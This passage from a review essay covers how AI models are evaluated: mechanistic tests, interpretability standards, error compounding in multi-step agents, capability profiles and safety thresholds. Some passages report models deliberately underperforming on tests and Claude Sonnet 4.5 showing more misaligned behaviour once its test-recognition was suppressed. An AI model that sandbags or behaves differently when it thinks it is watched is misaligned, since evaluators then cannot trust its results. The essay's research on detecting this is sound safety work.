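| Yes | Yes | 99.1% | 94.0% |

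The model that never saw a schema got about 94% of names right, presumably by learning that "url" usually means "website". It would probably fail on a database where the column had an unusual name, but Habibi and colleagues report no test of this.

Their mechanistic test changes one word in the schema and applies three rules to each of 100 examples:

- *Sensitivity*: the change must alter the model's preference between the right name and a wrong one by a minimum amount.
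- *Recovery*: restoring the original activation at that word, in a single layer, must undo at least 90% of the effect.
- *Reuse*: the layer that most often achieves this across the examples must also work for this one.

The model trained with schemas passed all three rules on 76% of examples, and the other model passed on 59%. Habibi and colleagues point out that this 17-point gap is larger than the gap in correct names, which is under six points. But the gap in correct whole queries is 22 points, so an ordinary accuracy measure separated the models better than the mechanistic one. The shortcut is also evident from the table without any internal evidence, since a model that gets 93.5% of names right with no schema can't be reading them from the schema.

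A pass rate of 59% is also very high for a model that had no chance to learn the mechanism. One reason may be that the second rule is too easy. The two prompts differ in only one word, so restoring the activation at that word in an early layer is almost the same as putting the word back. This should undo most of the effect in nearly any model, and layers 0–2 accounted for 89% of the passes in the model trained with schemas. A stricter test could patch only the later parts of the model that are supposed to match a request to a column.

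Checking whether a model follows the rules of a sound solution is still reasonable, and might help when the evaluator can't easily remove the information that a sound solution needs. But the evaluator has to suspect that the model ignores the schema before writing rules about the schema, and can usually test that suspicion by changing the input.

### Three standards for an interpretation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set out what an account of a model's internals would need before it could count as an evaluation. Benchmarks record what a model did, they argue, while a good interpretation could also help to repair a known fault, find a faulty mechanism behind a plausible answer, or anticipate a failure that nobody has seen yet. For this, its claims should meet three standards:

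- *Falsifiable*: a test or intervention could prove the claim wrong.
- *Reproducible*: the method finds the same mechanism again in repeated runs and under changes to the input.
- *Predictive*: the claim implies what the model will do in new conditions.

Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish requires a gender here, and the model chose the masculine. Suppose that one neuron causes this choice, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could represent "doctor", in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it could represent "male". Both readings fit every training example, and repeating the analysis on similar data would support both. They differ only in what they predict for new cases, such as a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor.

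Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the standards. One is concept bottleneck models, which have to base their predictions on concepts that experts chose in advance:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

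None of the four methods meets all three standards. That conclusion is fair, but some individual ratings are debatable. For example, attention patterns did predict behaviour on new inputs in the bracket experiment. Probing is rated "yes" for reproducibility, yet Huang's correctness probe lost much of its accuracy when only the currency sign changed. The ratings may depend as much on how researchers use a method as on the method itself.

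The table doesn't include causal variables found by DAS, which arguably come closer to meeting the standards. They are falsifiable, since two of the four causal models for Alpaca failed. They are also predictive on several tasks, though less so on code. Their reproducibility is least certain. Huang and colleagues got similar scores from three random samples of the data, but they did not vary the analysis as widely as in the sweep where 73% of pairs of circuit analyses reached different conclusions. A similar sweep for DAS could vary the causal model, the layer, the number of directions and the training pairs, then check whether the versions flag the same new answers as unreliable. If they did, an evaluator could rely on those warnings even if analysts disagreed about where in the model the variable is.

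## From small units to claims about whole tasks

An evaluator who can tell when a model is about to misjudge an income limit knows about only one step of the agency's work. A whole application might take ten steps, including reading the form, finding the household's income, choosing the right rule, applying it and writing the decision letter. The agency would probably give the job to an agent, a model that uses tools and acts over many steps. The agency needs to know how often the agent would get the final decision right.

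The simplest way to estimate a model's success rate on a whole task is to multiply its success rates on the steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and errors are independent, the model completes a ten-step task 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%, and a twenty-step task about 36% of the time. By the same formula, the longest task it can complete at least half the time is 13 steps at 95% step accuracy and 68 steps at 99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. It also reports that real models' step accuracy isn't constant and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes, so the formula is only a baseline.

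### Errors that come together

Suppose each of the ten steps goes wrong in 5% of applications. If all the errors fall on the same applications, perhaps because those forms are hard to read, 95% of applications contain no error. If no application contains more than one error, only 50% contain none. Multiplying the ten success rates gives 60%, which is near the bottom of this range.

Agents' errors seem to cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labelled each step of agents' runs as right or wrong. In software tasks, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a right step and 40.4% after a wrong one. An agent with these error rates throughout would get about 95% of its steps right. About 72% of its ten-step runs would contain no errors, compared with 61% if errors were equally frequent but independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cautions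 that a hard task may cause both the first error and the later ones. But in experiments, inserting wrong outputs into a model's history also lowers its later accuracy, so earlier errors cause some of the later ones.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared the multiplied estimate with measured results on whole tasks. Agents worked through jobs in simulated online services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks. Multiplying that rate across a chain of twenty subtasks gives an estimate of about 35%, but GPT-5.5 passed 72.7% of such chains.

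Part of this gap comes from the marking. The grader checks only the last subtask in a chain and the earlier ones it depends on, so an agent can skip the others. Successful runs on the longest chains typically made 14 calls for 20 subtasks. Wan and colleagues also think that an agent that can handle the early parts of a service tends to handle the later ones. Outside two services where no model completed the full chain, 77% of the failed runs had done the work correctly but gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. Nearly all of these runs were in two other services. An evaluator who multiplied average success rates would not have predicted that most of the failures would come from one kind of step in a few settings.

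Multiplying step scores can also give too high an estimate, because scores measured from clean starting points don't include failures that occur when agents build on their own earlier work. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from ChainSWE, a benchmark of linked software bugs. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Almost half of the later failures (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code.

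Peng and colleagues propose measuring the mismatch with a "horizon residual":

Γ = ln(predicted success / observed success)

The predicted figure is the product of the success rates for each step, measured from a correct starting point. Four repairs at 80% each give a prediction of 41%. If the agent completes all four only 10% of the time, Γ is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41. A positive value means that the agent does worse on the whole task than its step scores predict. In APIFlow-Bench, excluding the same two services, the average predicted rate over all models was 41.4% and the average observed rate was 74.4%, which gives a Γ of −0.59.

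The residual doesn't explain the mismatch. To find the cause, Peng and colleagues suggest experiments such as clearing the agent's history partway through a task. They also recommend reporting the number of steps in a task separately from the number that depend on one another. For example, renaming a hundred unrelated files takes many steps, but a mistake in one doesn't make the next harder.

### Checks and retries

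Suppose the agency adds a check after each step that catches 80% of errors, and a second attempt succeeds 95% of the time. Each step then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and all ten succeed 89% of the time. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so that only half of second attempts succeed, these rates fall to 97% and 74%.

Checking also helps more when something reveals the error. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a survival game, most agents eventually recovered from obvious setbacks such as a rejected building site. They did much worse when they had to prepare for later stages and nothing signalled a problem. *Locating Hidden Failures* found that agents never noticed their mistake in 38.5% of failed runs. In 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs, the final step looked correct on its own. The agency's software might reject a form with a missing date but would accept one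 with the wrong income.

Retrying a whole task helps less than it would if attempts failed independently. In APIFlow-Bench, deepseek-v4-flash succeeded in 88.4% of attempts. If its failures were independent, the model would almost never fail five times in a row, but it failed all five attempts on 7.7% of tasks. These tasks account for about two-thirds of its failed attempts.

Someone also has to recognise which of the five attempts is right, and an agent can't always undo what it has done. The agency, for example, can send an applicant only one decision letter. For such uses, Wan and colleagues recommend counting only tasks on which all five attempts succeed. By this standard, the 19 models scored between 42% and 86%, whereas they succeeded at least once on between 85% and 92% of tasks.

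### Training single steps, testing longer problems

Multiplication works better on problems that are pure chains of steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, studied this with four invented systems of algebra, so that models could not have memorised the answers. In one system, letters stand for base-7 digits and each term is a movement forwards or backwards. "FWD(ad) + BACK(ef)" means 3 forwards and 33 backwards, so the answer is 30 backwards, written "BACK(ec)".

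They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with roughly 3 to 12 billion parameters, on single operations only. The training was reinforcement learning with an automatic check of each answer. They then tested the models on 800 problems with two to five operations. For each problem, they compared two numbers:

- how often the model solved the whole problem;
- the product of its success rates on the separate operations, each tested with the correct result of the previous one supplied.

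Correlations between these numbers ranged from 0.69 to 0.96. Before training, some Llama and Gemma models scored close to zero on both, so the comparison provides little information about those models.

The paper uses the same arithmetic to explain why new abilities can seem to appear suddenly. A model that gets each operation right 30% of the time should solve a five-operation problem 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises each operation to 70%, the model should solve it 17% of the time. Among the longer problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable in at least one attempt in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. Training also made some single operations worse, especially in Llama and Gemma, so a model's overall score can improve even when it gets worse at one of the units.

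This is good evidence that single steps can be useful units for predicting performance on longer problems. But a high correlation means only that the two numbers rise together, so the product could still be consistently too high or too low. The problems also suit multiplication unusually well, because each one repeats a single kind of operation and provides no tools or feedback. And one success in eight attempts is far below what the agency would count as being able to do something.

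### From an ability profile to a suitability score

Most jobs don't divide neatly into steps. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, combine abilities instead. They estimated eight broad abilities for six models from Google and OpenAI, using benchmark items rated for what they demand. They also asked 410 employees to choose the five most important activities in their work. For each activity, the employees divided 100 points among the five mental capabilities that mattered most. The suitability score combines the two:

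S = (Σ wₖ θₖᵖ)^(1/p)

- θₖ is the model's level on ability k.
- wₖ is the weight of that ability for the activity, based on the employees' points. The weights add up to 1.
- p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses.

Suppose an activity gives equal weight to planning and language. One model has levels of 2 and 8, and another has 4.5 on both:

| p | Uneven model (2 and 8) | Even model (4.5 and 4.5) |
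|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 4 | 4.5 |
| −1 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Approaching −∞ (weakest ability only) | 2 | 4.5 |

The uneven model is better when p is 1 and worse when p is 0. The formula can't be applied directly at p = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, which Prunty and colleagues use by default. The data don't determine p, so the user has to choose it by deciding how far good language skills can compensate for poor planning.

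Prunty and colleagues tested the method in two ways. First, they simulated 20 agents with known abilities, generated their answers to the benchmark items, and tried to recover the abilities from those answers. The recovered suitability scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ones. They generated the answers using the method's own assumptions, so this result shows only that the calculation can work if those assumptions hold. Second, they varied p and the sharpness of the weights. On average, nearly 12 of the 15 pairs of models kept their order, and Gemini 3.1 Pro remained the best model for 17 of 18 activities.

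They did not compare the scores with results on real work, and they describe the scores as "comparative rather than calibrated". A weight measures how much an ability matters to a task, but not what level the task requires. The score can help someone choose which model to try first, but it can't show that any of them is good enough. It is also of little use for choosing which tasks to automate, because employees gave similar weights to most activities and the models ranked in nearly the same order each time. Finally, the profiles describe models without tools. A program that tracks which documents an applicant has sent could make up for a model's poor memory, but the score would not reflect this at any value of p.

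### A threshold for dangerous capability

Developers' safety frameworks also make claims about whole tasks. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with tools reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

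The best evidence that a model has crossed such a threshold is that it successfully attacks realistic, isolated copies of such systems. A high score in a "cybersecurity" category is a reason to run these tests, but it doesn't show that a model can complete an attack alone. An ability profile has the same limitation, and a suitability score is even less informative because it has no pass mark.

Showing that a model is below the threshold is harder, but small units can help. Suppose an attack has five steps and the model succeeds at each one 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds in 0.24% of attempts, so an evaluator who ran it 128 times would have a 73% chance of seeing no successes. But an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. Testing the steps separately would reveal a risk that the whole-task test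 would probably miss. If the model almost never completed one of the steps, even with the earlier ones done for it, that would be evidence of safety, provided the attack could not succeed without that step.

Internal mechanisms might one day support a stronger claim, that a model probably lacks a whole capability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes this idea, called "enumerative safety". If researchers could list every component of a model and found none related to bioweapons, they could predict that the model probably can't explain how to make them. The sparse autoencoders studied so far don't provide a complete list. Even with one, researchers might miss a dangerous capability that depends on ordinary components. For example, a model might plan a cyberattack with the same routines it uses to fix bugs, so a search for "attack" components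 would find nothing.

Sharkey and colleagues suggest a more immediate use for internal evidence, which is to detect models that deliberately underperform on tests. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the evaluator would be checking whether the model was trying. A model's failure to carry out an attack is weak evidence about its capability if it wasn't trying to carry one out.

### Whether small units are the wrong level

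*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that researchers should stop expecting much from small internal units. It describes large AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the behaviour of the whole is hard to trace to any of them. Similarly, meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron.

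Their second argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to use would leave out the unusual cases, where failures are most likely to be dangerous. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a usable explanation has to fit in about a paragraph. If a short explanation did capture everything, they add, a much simpler model could probably do the same job.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months analysing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did one task. The parts of the model they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can use to detect or change a trait such as honesty. They therefore object to small units but still favour looking inside models.

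The record is a better argument than the analogy. Weather forecasts calculate how air moves between many small regions without following molecules, so the useful level may lie somewhere in the middle. The compression argument is strong against explaining a whole model but weaker against explaining one behaviour, which may depend little on most of the model's weights. Short explanations can also predict unusual cases. For example, the circuit for choosing a name in GPT-2 small correctly implied that the model would make more mistakes when the right name appeared twice.

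Some leading interpretability researchers have accepted much of the criticism. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, says that nearly complete reverse-engineering of models still seems far out of reach, partly because sparse autoencoders leave errors and models compensate when researchers disable a part. Nanda's team now starts from a practical problem with a measurable result and tries the simplest method first.

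Its main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had found no misaligned behaviour in its existing tests, but the model had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition, then subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than this one. The researchers' partial understanding of the model was enough to show that the original result was unreliable. The true rate may differ from 8%, because the intervention may have had side effects. Google DeepMind describes ruling these out as a core difficulty of such work.

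Researchers who take this approach judge a unit only by whether it helps with a particular problem, and give up on finding a model's natural units. One researcher objected in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that judging research by its expected benefit discourages the curiosity behind most major discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The pragmatic standard seems right for evaluators, who have to support particular claims, but it may be a poor guide to basic research, whose uses are hard to foresee.

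Sharkey, Nanda and colleagues go further, arguing that a finite set of tests can't reveal behaviour that appears only in circumstances nobody thought to test. They call predicting such behaviour without understanding a model's internals "arguably impossible". That goes too far, because demand ratings predicted success on new kinds of task without any internal evidence, although those tasks came from known benchmarks. The case for internal evidence is stronger for rare behaviour, such as a response to a hidden trigger, which ordinary tests are unlikely to produce even once.

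### From small models to frontier agents

Most evidence about circuits comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Han and colleagues, who found separate groups of neurons for language and reasoning, tested models with up to 123 billion parameters, but on short problems such as sums. Researchers have used attribution graphs to trace parts of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, one output at a time.

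Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction for mathematical reasoning found in a small model carries over to a larger one. They compared the activations of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after the later stage of its training, and took the average difference as the direction. They then translated it using a linear map fitted from that model's activations to those of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without this later training. Adding the translated direction while the larger model ran raised its score on a mathematics test from 61.1% to 71.3%, compared with 67.8% for the version of the larger model that had received the later training.

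The result suggests that some internal directions are similar in models of different sizes, at least within one family. It also shows that an ordinary test can understate what a model could do, which matters for safety thresholds. Balasubramanian and colleagues think the direction makes the larger model more likely to use reasoning it had already learned, but the direction doesn't explain how either model does mathematics. The increase from 4 to 14 billion parameters is also small compared with the gap between these models and frontier models.

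In addition to the gap in size, Sharkey and colleagues note that capabilities often involve many steps in sequence, while most mechanistic research studies a model's prediction at a single moment. Google DeepMind also says that most existing methods struggle with long chains of reasoning and with agents in complex environments. Activation patching, for example, needs two runs that match closely enough for an activation from one to make sense in the other. If two agents choose different tools at the third step, they will soon read different documents, and there may then be no matching place to patch.

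Researchers could get around this by saving an agent's run just before an important decision and studying that decision alone. In the agency's case, the decision might be whether a payment counts as income. Researchers might find a mechanism that predicts errors there, but they would still have to measure how often the agent reaches the decision with the right documents and whether a later step corrects the mistake.
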